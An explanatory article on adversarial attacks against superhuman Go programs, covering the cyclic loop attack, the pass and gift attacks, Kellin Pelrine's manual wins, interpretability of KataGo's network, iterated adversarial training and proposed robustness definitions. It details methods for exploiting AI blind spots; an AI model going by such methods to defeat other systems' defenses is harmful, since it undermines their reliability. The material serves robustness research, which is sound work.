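Even simple programs could exploit this weakness. A script that placed stones at random around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. An older version of KataGo, also without search, lost every game to an opponent that chose legal moves at random. A little search was enough to defend against these attacks. The scripts did badly once KataGo had four visits per move, and the trained adversary's win rate fell to 15% at eight visits and to about zero at 32.

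Wang and colleagues argue against the objection that KataGo lost on a technicality. A person so far ahead might also have passed, and some people suspected that KataGo passed because its settings made it behave like a human player, but Wang and colleagues had turned those settings off. KataGo had trained under the rules used in these games at least as often as under any other set, and its network always received the current rules as an input. The adversary's network also learned to predict the results of these games almost perfectly, so the scoring was not too hard for a network to learn.

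The reply shows that KataGo made a real mistake under rules it had trained on, but the mistake still matters little to Go players, who would never score a game that way. The researchers answered this objection by blocking the attack and training again.

Their patch stopped KataGo from passing while it had a legal move outside its completely secure territory. The pass adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The patch barely affected KataGo's normal strength. The patched version won 46% of its games against the ordinary one, with and without search.

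The patch to KataGo created a new weakness, because passing is sometimes the right move. In some positions, whichever player moves first in a shared area loses stones there. Another adversary learned to set up such positions against the patched KataGo but lost to the ordinary version, so the team tested its next attack against both.

### The cyclic attack in one game

Training against the patched KataGo produced a second adversary, which won by capturing a large group of stones. A Go expert on the team annotated one of its games, in which KataGo was Black and used 1,600 visits per move.

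White, the adversary, played badly from the start. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 90%, and the expert agreed that a strong human in KataGo's position would have had a large advantage.

At move 20, White began building a small group in the upper left. The group had too little room to make two eyes, so by normal standards it was dead. Elsewhere White mostly played on the second and third lines, near the edge, which left the center to Black. The expert suspects that this helped later, because KataGo tends not to respond to moves in areas where it is already strong.

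At move 74, White began to use the apparently dead stones. Black had to surround them to keep them dead, and over more than 100 moves White led Black into joining the surrounding stones into a closed loop. Meanwhile, White was building a second ring around that loop.

A surrounded group is dead only if the stones around it are safe. Black's loop was now caught between White's stones inside and outside it, and it would be captured once White filled its last liberties. The expert says that any human of KataGo's normal strength would have found one of several simple moves to save it, and that someone who had been playing for only a few months might have too. KataGo could still have saved the loop at move 189 and won by a huge margin, but it played elsewhere, and after that the loop could not escape. The game went on for another 109 moves, but Black had no way to make up the loss.

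In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In some games it swings wildly between winning and losing before it settles. The adversary's estimates change more gradually and are less confident. KataGo's losses clearly don't result from a calculated risk, but these estimates don't explain why its network misjudges loops.

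The adversary began to rely mainly on loops only partway through training. After about 220 million steps, it was beating KataGo when KataGo played without search. It did this by attacking large groups that were short of liberties, most of which weren't loops. It surrounded them with single stones that KataGo could have captured, and KataGo often lost the group by filling one of the group's last two liberties itself. This method hardly ever worked when KataGo searched. By about 270 million steps, the adversary was mostly using loops, and after about 500 million it was regularly beating versions of KataGo that searched. The final version had trained for 545 million steps.

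### How often the attack worked

The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for the final adversary, which used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins against patched KataGo | Adversary's wins against ordinary KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| 1 million | Not reported | 82% of 50 games |
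| 10 million | Not reported | 72% of 50 games |

The researchers estimate that KataGo surpasses the best human players at around 128 visits, so at 4,096 it is far stronger than any of them. The 97.3% win rate at that setting means its exploitability is at least 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5. The last two rows are less precise because each is based on only 50 games. The true win rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. Still, a human professional would have almost no chance against KataGo at that setting, where a single move takes over an hour even on an expensive home computer.

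Most of these games ended in lopsided scores. *Cyclic attack*, a page on the project's website, lists ten games against patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, by between 47.5 and 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to set up the trap, so it has almost nothing if the trap fails.

The team's expert examined ten games that the adversary lost. In all of them, the adversary had led KataGo into forming a loop or coming within one stone of forming one. In six games, KataGo broke through the outer ring or connected the loop to another group, though it may have been making routine moves to finish a won game. In the other four, the adversary was at one point within two turns of capturing the loop but let it escape. Some of these failures came from the shortcut in the adversary's search. It relied on KataGo's policy network,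 which predicted that KataGo would not defend, so it delayed the capture, but KataGo was using search and did defend.

The adversary could have avoided some losses by using more computation to predict KataGo's replies. It lost nine of the 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and had held a winning position in five of those. The researchers went back to its last chance to win in each of the five and let it simulate KataGo's search as well. It found the winning move every time, in two cases after simulating only ten visits for each reply. The published win rates therefore probably understate how often this attack could succeed.

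Training the final adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or 14% of the estimated computation for KataGo's own training. An earlier version that used 7.6% won 94% of its games against patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. These percentages are low because KataGo had been training for years by then. The final adversary still used more than four times as much computation as the main KataGo training run that Wu described in 2019. Much of that computation went to KataGo's searches in the later stages of the adversary's training. The adversary played only about a million games, less than 2% of the number in KataGo's training.

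### A program that loses to beginners

Even after all that training, the adversary was bad at Go. Tony Wang, a team member and novice player, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. *Human games*, another page on the project's website, reports that he beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points both times.

The researchers also put the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and settled at a rank of about 17 kyu. Amateurs start at about 30 kyu, count down to 1 kyu as they improve, and then move up from 1 dan, so 17 kyu is still a novice level.

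This may slightly underestimate the adversary, because it chose its moves assuming that its human opponents would reply like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a more accurate assumption would have helped much, since the adversary also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo. In any case, it meets their standard for an attack, because it beats KataGo but loses to people KataGo would easily beat.

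The attack also struggled against a very early, much weaker version of KataGo. When that version was far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, and some of them happened to save the group under attack. The team's expert suspects that it was no better than later versions at recognizing the danger. Human beginners often make such moves too, because they can't tell when they need to defend.

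### Beating KataGo by hand

Kellin Pelrine, the expert who analyzed the games, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and then used it himself without computer help during play. He is a very strong amateur, whom the Financial Times describes as one level below the top amateur ranking. Mezha.Media reports that he told the newspaper the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

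Pelrine's main opponent was JBXKata005, a customized KataGo that someone outside the team ran on KGS. It was ranked 9 dan and was the strongest program available there at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the one he lost, he still captured the loop, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

He then gave the program a handicap of three stones, then five, then nine, and won at each handicap. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional given nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent. In the 2026 match, by contrast, Shin Jin-seo received the handicap.

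Pelrine describes the attack as a few overlapping tasks. The attacker places a group where the program will surround it, then surrounds the program's encircling stones. The attacker must make the capture of those stones certain before the program defends them, while holding enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Pelrine also beat a newer KataGo network using 100,000 visits per move. He played White and had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95, he had arranged the stones so that filling the last gap in the loop was Black's best move. Completing the loop is therefore not always a mistake, but KataGo erred by leaving it undefended afterward. Pelrine had surrounded it by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when its stones in that part of the board could no longer escape.

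In the nine-stone game, the extra stones made the first task slightly harder because they surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start. He had completed a ring around the loop by move 141, but it had many weak points. The program could easily have made its group safe or captured important stones in the ring, but it did neither. It resigned at move 227 after losing the loop.

These games show that the adversary found more than exact sequences of moves that happen to upset KataGo's network. A person can't memorize thousands of such sequences. Pelrine won with a general plan that he adapted to each game, against a program whose network he could not consult.

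These results don't show that any amateur could do the same. Pelrine had to read fights around a large group while keeping the rest of the game close, which a typical club player would find much harder. He was also one of the researchers, though many other people have since beaten KataGo and other strong programs in the same way. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that newly trained adversaries could still beat later KataGo networks that had trained on looped positions, and that a human expert could copy those attacks.

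Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* called Pelrine's success a rare human win at Go since AlphaGo's victory in 2016. The bot's help was essential. KataGo had been freely available since 2019 and many professionals and enthusiasts used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. They list loops among the known failures of Go programs, but say nobody had known that a player could bring them about consistently. Loops rarely form in normal games, so players had little reason to study them.

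### Other programs

The adversary had trained only against KataGo. To find out whether other superhuman programs shared the weakness, Wang's team tested the adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

These rates are low but remarkable for a player of novice strength. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo used 80,000. At those settings, both programs won most of their games against KataGo with 128 visits, and even the best human players would almost never beat them.

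The low win rates may reflect the adversary's limits more than the other programs' defenses. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it kept mispredicting its opponents' moves. Pelrine could adjust, and he won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. He also beat it at 100,000 visits. Nine games are too few for a precise win rate, and all nine were against a weaker setting than the adversary had faced. But his results suggest that Leela Zero shares much of KataGo's weakness, and that the adversary was bad at exploiting it in an unfamiliar opponent.

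Other players have used the cyclic attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent. But the attack needs space. The adversary practiced on boards of many sizes but formed loops and won only on boards of 12×12 or larger.

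## Why does the program fail to see the danger?

KataGo doesn't have to look far ahead to save its loops. In 25 games that Wang's team sampled, its last chance to save the loop came on average about six moves before the capture, and in six games only three moves before. KataGo reads much longer sequences in ordinary fights. The possible explanations, more than one of which could be true, are too little search, a faulty rule that the network has learned, the type of network, and KataGo's training against itself.

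### Too little search?

The adversary wins less often when KataGo uses more visits, but Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove KataGo recognizes the danger better. More search also makes KataGo's replies harder for the adversary to predict. And KataGo might simply form fewer loops, which would reduce its losses even if it were no better at recognizing when a loop is in danger.

To test KataGo's judgment directly, Kellin Pelrine took ten games that it had lost at 1,600 visits per move. In each, he found the last position that it could still have won, and the team let KataGo search that position for longer. Some moves were inconclusive because they only postponed the decision.

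| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The team then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. They gave it a billion visits for each position, about 100 times the number that programs use in typical computer tournaments, and it chose a losing move in all five.

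The two results are compatible because the positions came from different adversaries. The first ten came from an older version of the adversary that had trained only against KataGo with 256 visits or fewer, so it didn't need traps that a longer search would miss. The final adversary had trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits. The last five positions were also harder because they were selected after a million visits had failed to find the right move in them.

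Wang and colleagues measured the difference in depth. In 25 wins by the older adversary, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it. In 25 wins by the final adversary against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves, and none took fewer than five. A long search can solve the shallowest traps. With 500,000 visits, KataGo solved five of the six three-move traps, and it solved the sixth with 2.5 million.

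Two extra moves can greatly increase the number of visits a search needs. If a search sends one visit in ten down the critical line at each move, it needs about a million visits to reach a capture six moves away even once, and about 100 million to reach one eight moves away. A single visit also hardly changes a move's average evaluation. If the value network rates every position before the capture as won, each useless alternative looks like a good defense until the search has refuted it separately.

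Tseng and colleagues suggest a way to judge how well extra search makes up for a weakness. As a program gets more visits, its results improve against a copy of itself whose visits stay fixed. If its results improve much more slowly against an adversary, search is a poor remedy. By this measure, none of the programs they tried to defend held up well against the strongest adversaries.

More search therefore helps, but a lack of search can't explain why KataGo needs hundreds of thousands of visits to detect a capture three moves away. The problem must start with the network's estimates, which guide the search.

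### A rule that breaks on loops

David Wu suspects that the network learned a way to count liberties that works for nearly all groups but fails for large loops. He proposed this explanation, posting as polytope, in the online discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information mainly between neighboring points. Information about a distant stone arrives in many small steps, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. A natural way to count a group's liberties under this constraint is to pass running totals along its stones.

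If four stones in a row, A to D, touch 1, 0, 2 and 1 separate liberties, a running total passed to the right is 1 after A, 1 after B and 3 after C. Adding D's own liberty gives the correct count of 4. A running total passed to the left gives the correct count at A. At B and C, the correct count is the sum of the totals from both sides and the stone's own liberties. The method also works for branching groups, as long as there is only one route between any two stones.

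In a ring of 12 stones with 4 liberties, a total moving clockwise has counted all 4 by the time it returns to its starting point. But it carries no record of that point, so it continues, reaching 8 after a second lap and 12 after a third. The totals moving counterclockwise add the same amount. A group that is about to run out of liberties therefore looks very safe to the program.

A correct method would need to track the liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write code that follows links from one item to the next without marking the items already visited, so that the code fails when the links form a loop.

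Training rarely required the network to learn the harder method. Wu estimates that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are extremely common, and a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape.

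The original poster doubted that this fully explained the failure, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that those problems support his explanation because they contain no large loop. He had also edited positions so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a loop, while the group inside remained surrounded. KataGo judged the edited positions correctly. It didn't matter whether the liberties were outside the loop or shared with the group inside.

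A further difficulty with this explanation is that KataGo's network receives liberty counts as an input, so it should not need to count a group's current liberties. But the network still has to judge the group's eyes and the liberties it could gain, which also affect whether the group is safe, and the same kind of double counting could happen there. Wu didn't claim to have the details right, but he was more than 70% confident in the general idea that the problem came from a convolutional network having too few examples of loops.

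### What changes inside the network

Wang's team tested the effect of the loop with pairs of positions that were almost identical:

- In a position from a real game between Pelrine and KataGo, they changed the color of one stone.
- In a position they had built by hand, they swapped the colors of two neighboring stones.
- In a position based on one of the adversary's games, they moved one stone by one point.

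Each change broke the loop or left it incomplete. It didn't affect which groups would live or what the best next moves were, and it changed the score by at most one point. Yet many versions of KataGo gave very different evaluations of the two boards in the first two pairs.

The researchers then compared the numbers inside the network for the two boards in each pair. The version they studied has about 40 main layers, each with 256 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. At layer 25, the numbers for the two boards were fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board, most clearly those labeled M4 and K15.

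These two channels stood out in all three pairs, though less strongly in the third, where the looped group was safe. As a control, the team made a similar small change in a position where the loop was already broken, and the channels showed nothing unusual. The channels also differed between this version of KataGo and a later one trained on looped positions.

This is good evidence that the network responds to the loop itself, and not just to an unfamiliar arrangement of stones. It fits Wu's explanation but doesn't show that the channels contain a liberty count. The version trained on loops begins to differ from the previous one well before layer 26, most noticeably around layer 21, so Wang and colleagues think the two channels may only reflect an error that starts in an earlier layer. A stronger test would alter the channels without moving any stones and check whether KataGo's evaluation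 changed.

No published study appears to have traced the error through the network in this way. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, which examined how Leela Zero reads ladders, argues that Go networks suit such work because they are fairly small and need general methods, such as a way to count liberties that works for a group of any size or shape anywhere on the board. A researcher who had studied Leela Zero's network wrote in the discussion of Wu's idea that a rough explanation of the cyclic attack was probably not hard to find. However, a group that had looked at a related liberty-counting problem had made little progress.

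### Does another kind of network help?

Wu also tried looped positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another copy of AlphaZero), and all three misjudged the positions badly. Like KataGo, these programs use convolutional networks, so convolution was an obvious possible cause.

In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each part of the board can use information from every other part within a single layer, so the network does not have to pass totals from neighbor to neighbor. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a 16-layer vision transformer, a version designed for images, and trained it from scratch through self-play.

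The new program was weaker than KataGo, but the researchers estimate that with 65,536 visits per move its rating was slightly above the highest any human had reached. It won two of three games against professionals. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, it fell behind in the third during a Flying Dagger opening.

The transformer was also vulnerable to the cyclic attack. An adversary tuned to beat it won 78% of their games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games when the transformer used 512 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand.

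The tuned adversary also did very well against a convolutional network that Tseng's team had trained for comparison, so the weakness it found was not peculiar to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable to the original adversary early in training, and grew more vulnerable as they got stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so the transformer may have a slight advantage.

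The transformer was still highly vulnerable on 13×13 boards, and it misjudged a loop that the researchers built by hand on an 11×11 board. If it failed because 16 layers are too few to take in a large loop, smaller boards should have made the task easier. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

They conclude that convolution is not the cause. The experiment at least shows that a program can have the weakness without convolution, though convolution may still contribute to it in KataGo. Part of Wu's explanation could also still be right. A transformer could learn a different shortcut that fails in only one game in a thousand, and training would be just as unlikely to correct it. Wu had said before the experiment that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

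Networks that combine convolutional and transformer layers have given more encouraging results. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues (2024) compared one with a convolutional network. Both played Wang's adversary from 24 positions that already contained a loop, with 30 games from each position. The convolutional network lost about 70% of its games and the mixed network about 24%.

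The networks also predicted who would own the points on the board at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. A network that answered 0 everywhere, meaning "undecided", would have an error of about 1. The convolutional network was therefore often confidently wrong, and the mixed one did no better on average than a network that always answered 0.

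Ju and colleagues also mapped which parts of the board the mixed network uses when it processes a given point. One map highlighted the white stones that would survive to the end of the game, although they were scattered across the board. This shows that the network can combine information from distant parts of the board, but it doesn't show that this is why the network judged loops better.

The larger problem is that nobody trained a new adversary against the mixed network. Tseng's transformer also looked fairly safe when it had faced only the original adversary.

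### Training against itself

Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution as the cause and name self-play as a likely one. If both copies of a program rate a looped group as safe, the side that could capture it doesn't try. The group survives, and the program learns from one more game in which a loop was safe. It would discover the mistake only if one copy attacked a group that its own network rates as safe.

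One failed experiment fits this explanation. Tseng's team tried starting an adversary from KataGo's own network, and its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other adversaries had made clear progress. The team can't rule out that it would have improved eventually. The original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred days of computing before it suddenly found a method that worked against KataGo using a lot of search. A half-finished cyclic attack is bad play, so a program that improves in small steps gets little reward for moving toward a complete one.

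Fictitious play is one of the idealized forms of self-play that provably avoid such traps. In it, each new strategy is the best possible reply to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that learns only to beat its latest version cycles through rock, paper and scissors forever. If it replies to its whole history instead, its average play approaches an equal mix of the three, which no opponent can exploit.

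The mathematical guarantee depends on finding the best reply every time. KataGo's training only adjusts the network slightly, using a sample of recent games. A best reply to KataGo would beat it at least as often as the cyclic adversary does, but self-play never produced one.

### Do cycles disappear at the top?

Go is non-transitive, like rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

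There was reason to expect few such cycles among strong players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) picture a game's possible strategies as a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how non-transitive play is at that level. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to almost everyone, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play.

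Go provably contains enormous cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Two players can use their early moves as a code to identify their strategies. A table fixed in advance determines which strategy should win, and the player using the other one loses on purpose. If each player can send n bits before the result is settled, the table can cover 2<sup>n</sup> strategies and arrange their wins and losses in any pattern, including one giant cycle. In Go each player can send at least 1,000 bits, so the game has a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies. These strategies are weak and very artificial, and a person trying to win would be unlikely to use one.

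The claim that cycles become rarer near the top is based on measurements. Czarnecki and colleagues found the spinning-top shape in nine different games. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on Chinese chess, reports the same narrowing at high ratings in data from real games.

Wang and colleagues present their attack as evidence against this picture, because KataGo is stronger than any human and yet is part of a cycle in which it beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. But the attack may instead show that KataGo is not near the top in the relevant sense. In a simplified model that Czarnecki's team uses, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. All members of a cycle must therefore be in the same layer, so KataGo shares a layer with the amateurs who beat the adversary. Ratings place KataGo far above those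 amateurs because ratings measure only average-case strength. Measurements based on ordinary players' games would also miss this cycle.

Czarnecki and colleagues had warned that training can produce strategies that beat the opponents used in training but are easy to exploit. They cited exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2.

Networks trained without self-play can also have this weakness. Ju and colleagues tested two networks that had learned from a million human games and none of their own. In one position, the convolutional network predicted that the looped stones would survive when they were about to be captured. Some of its losses may reflect weaker play, because it had only 10 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the KataGo network that Wang's team attacked. But large loops are also rare in human games, so its training data would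 have included few examples of one being captured.

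## Can the weakness be trained away?

If KataGo misjudges loops because its training games rarely contain them, one remedy is to add more games with loops. David Wu started doing this in December 2022. Researchers have since attacked the retrained program several times, each time training an adversary that could beat it.

### KataGo's defense

Wu wrote positions by hand in which a cyclic attack was already in progress. KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games from them and then played both sides as usual. When the loop died, the network learned from a kind of loss that almost never occurred in ordinary self-play. The share was small so that KataGo would keep its strength in normal games. Online players later found other loops that fooled the program, and Wu added those too. Tseng and colleagues report that the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

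Adversarial training worked against the original adversary. By May 2023, that adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo playing with only 32 visits per move. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, reports that even without search, KataGo won 1,882 of 2,000 games against it.

The researchers then trained the adversary further against the repaired network, using about half as much computation as its original training. Afterward it won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing a loop, but it now built the loop at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

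Before the repair, the original adversary had won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits, so the repair had some lasting effect. But KataGo had evidently learned to defend the loops it had trained on better than loops in general.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues next attacked the network from December 2023, which had a year of this extra training. They started one adversary from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use loops, hoping it would find a different attack. After training with 6% as much computation as KataGo, it won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits. The researchers estimate that KataGo's network is already superhuman at 64 visits.

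The new attack depends on positional superko, a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Without some rule against repetition, two players could capture and recapture the same stones forever.

Take three neighboring points in a row, with a KataGo stone on the middle one. The adversary's stones surround the left side of the row and KataGo's surround the right end. KataGo now adds a stone that it has no reason to play:

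| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | Empty | KataGo | Empty |
| KataGo plays on the left | KataGo | KataGo | Empty |
| The adversary plays on the right and captures both stones | Empty | Empty | Adversary |
| KataGo wants to play in the middle and recapture | Empty | KataGo | Empty |

The recapture would repeat the first position, so the rule forbids it. The adversary can then fill the middle point, which turns the left one into an eye. If its group already had one eye elsewhere, the group is now safe when it should have died. KataGo could still recapture if it first made a threat elsewhere that the adversary had to answer, because the board would then be different. The attack therefore works best when KataGo has few such threats.

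The gift is a strange mistake, because KataGo would gain nothing from it even if the recapture were legal. KataGo also trained with the superko rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes a typical game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and did so repeatedly afterward. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, so offering more stones there became dangerous. KataGo did so again at move 344, which revived a large dead group. KataGo was probably still ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

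Wu found that the network's outputs for such positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. His best guess is that the network overgeneralized, because the rule almost never affects the right move and similar shapes occur in ordinary games where the gift does no harm. This error, like the one involving loops, comes from a habit that fails in very rare cases.

Extra search helps much more against the gift attack than against loops, because KataGo only has to look two or three moves ahead. Kellin Pelrine won with the gift attack when KataGo used one visit per move, but he failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits, where KataGo never offered the stones.

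### Bigger loops

The December 2023 network also remained vulnerable to loops. After further training, a cyclic adversary won 65% of its games against the network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

Pelrine found this version hard to copy. He won a game at 512 visits after more than 20 failed attempts, in which KataGo detected the danger in time. In the game he won, he chose a last preparatory move that also threatened to capture a valuable tail of stones attached to the loop. The threat was worth making for its own sake, and KataGo let him take the tail. It could still have saved the loop and kept a considerable lead, but it played elsewhere.

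In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built larger, oblong loops, and used it against the network from May 2024. These are the main results against KataGo's official networks:

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defense | Original loop | 4,096 | 97% |
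| May 2023 | Loop at the side | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Loop with a new inner shape | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Loop with a new inner shape | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Larger loop | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |

The adversaries behind the 47% and 75% figures had different amounts of training and started from different points, so each figure measures only how well one particular attack worked. The rise does not mean that the defense was making KataGo worse, since someone might have found an equally good attack on the May 2023 network with more effort.

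The larger loop was also easier for a person to use. Pelrine used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits after only two failed attempts.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Wu could train against a new attack only after somebody had found it. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process. They started with the June 2022 network and the original adversary, and trained the two in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. When the defender's results stopped improving, the researchers froze it and trained the adversary to beat it.

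In each round, the defender soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against that round's adversary, though it rarely reached 100%. It could also still beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds.

But the adversary kept finding new loops. After the ninth round of defense, the researchers trained the adversary once more, and it beat the final defender in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It most often used a version that began with a small diamond of four stones in the middle of the loop. The researchers say a person would find all these variations about equally easy to defend against.

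The last adversary's training took 26% as much computation as the defender's, counting all the earlier rounds on both sides. Most of the defender's total went into KataGo's original training, so that percentage makes the attack look less demanding than it was. The nine rounds added about 6,600 days on a single graphics processor to the defender's training, and all of the adversary's training took about 7,300.

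An attacker would not normally have the adversaries from earlier rounds to build on. To test the defense against a newcomer, the researchers trained two more adversaries that had taken no part in the nine rounds. *Iterated adversarial training* reports how they did against the final defender:

| New adversary | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Started before the original adversary had learned to use loops | 81% | 4% |
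| Started from the finished original adversary | 91.5% | 5% |

The adversary in the first row needed 5% as much computation as the defender. It discovered on its own an indirect way to capture loops. It got the defender to place pairs of stones with a gap between them, normally an efficient and secure shape. Much later, it threatened to cut through the gaps. Each time the defender filled a gap to stay connected, it used up one of its own liberties, until the whole loop could be captured.

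The other adversary passed on its first few turns and placed its first stone at move 9. One of KataGo's settings would have let the defender, when playing White, win immediately by passing in reply. The researchers found that changing this setting defeated the adversary, but they expect that training with the changed setting would have produced a different attack.

The defense clearly failed at 512 visits, since the program is still superhuman at that setting, but it made the weakness much harder to find at 4,096 visits. Both new adversaries stopped improving there, whereas the original adversary beat the undefended KataGo at that level fairly quickly once it could win at lower ones.

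However, the last adversary from the nine rounds could still exploit the weakness at 16 times as many visits. Some defenders might also have seemed secure during training, because the adversaries trained to beat them in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly. The final adversary beat all of those defenders. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck. An attack may therefore fail because of the attacker's limitations, even when the defense is weak.

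The defense also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the final defender, a difference of about 115 Elo points. Perfect play would be both as strong as possible and impossible to exploit, so Go doesn't require a trade-off between strength and robustness. The trade-off appeared here because much of the defender's extra training was against a weak and peculiar opponent.

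### Why so many examples are needed

Wu thinks the different loops in these attacks should not be taken too seriously as separate discoveries. The number of possible fights around a loop is enormous, and an adversary that has found one winning weakness gains nothing by finding a second.

Fights involving loops differ in the size of the loop, whether it has an eye and how large the eye is, how many liberties each group has, and whether the group inside is alive. If there were ten such features with three possibilities each, there would be 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, kinds of fight. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play produces them constantly. Most of what the network learns from them evidently doesn't carry over to loops.

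In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives an example of a rule that stops working in a loop. An eye is false if the opponent can break it up by capturing some of the stones around it. Players usually judge this from the four points diagonally next to the eye, which is normally false if the opponent controls two or more of them. But in a loop, the stones on either side of the eye may be connected the long way around, so a group with two apparently false eyes can live. Go players call this shape a two-headed dragon.

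People also misjudge the two-headed dragon at first, but Wu says they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it, while a network needs examples covering most of the combinations.

Tseng and colleagues see two ways forward. One is to make networks learn more from each example, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The other is to find attacks using less computation, so that a defender can train against many more of them. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Learning to resist a known attack took little computation, but the attacker trained last and needed to find only one weakness that the defender had missed.

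### What would count as robust?

A program can't be expected to beat every possible opponent, so Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions of robustness, each describing a different kind of failure.

A program is *human-robust* if it doesn't lose in situations where a person would have done better. More exactly, suppose an all-knowing observer can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill, who doesn't know how the game will turn out. The program is not human-robust if there are decisions where the person would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result.

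The definition includes an observer because a person can't fairly be expected to know when a superhuman program is about to fail. The word "intentionally" excludes habits that merely happen to help, such as beginners' unnecessary captures, which can stop a cyclic attack. A program that loses to a much stronger one can still meet the definition, since a person who took over would also lose.

None of the programs in the study met this standard. An amateur could save the loop almost every time by capturing the group inside it first, and could stop the gift attack by not giving away the stones.

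A program's *training-compute robustness* at level p is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins at least 1 − p of its games against the program, without using more computation per move than the program does. The adversary with the larger loops won about 75% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits, after training with 9% as much computation as the network. So at p = 0.25, the network's robustness is at most about 9% of the computation used to train it. The true figure may be lower, because it may be possible to train an equally successful adversary with less computation.

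A program can never score above 100% at p = 0.5, because an attacker could always repeat the program's training and get an equally strong program, which would win half the games.

The third definition, *inference-compute robustness*, is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as the program searches longer. It uses the earlier comparison between the program's results against the adversary and its results against a copy of itself.

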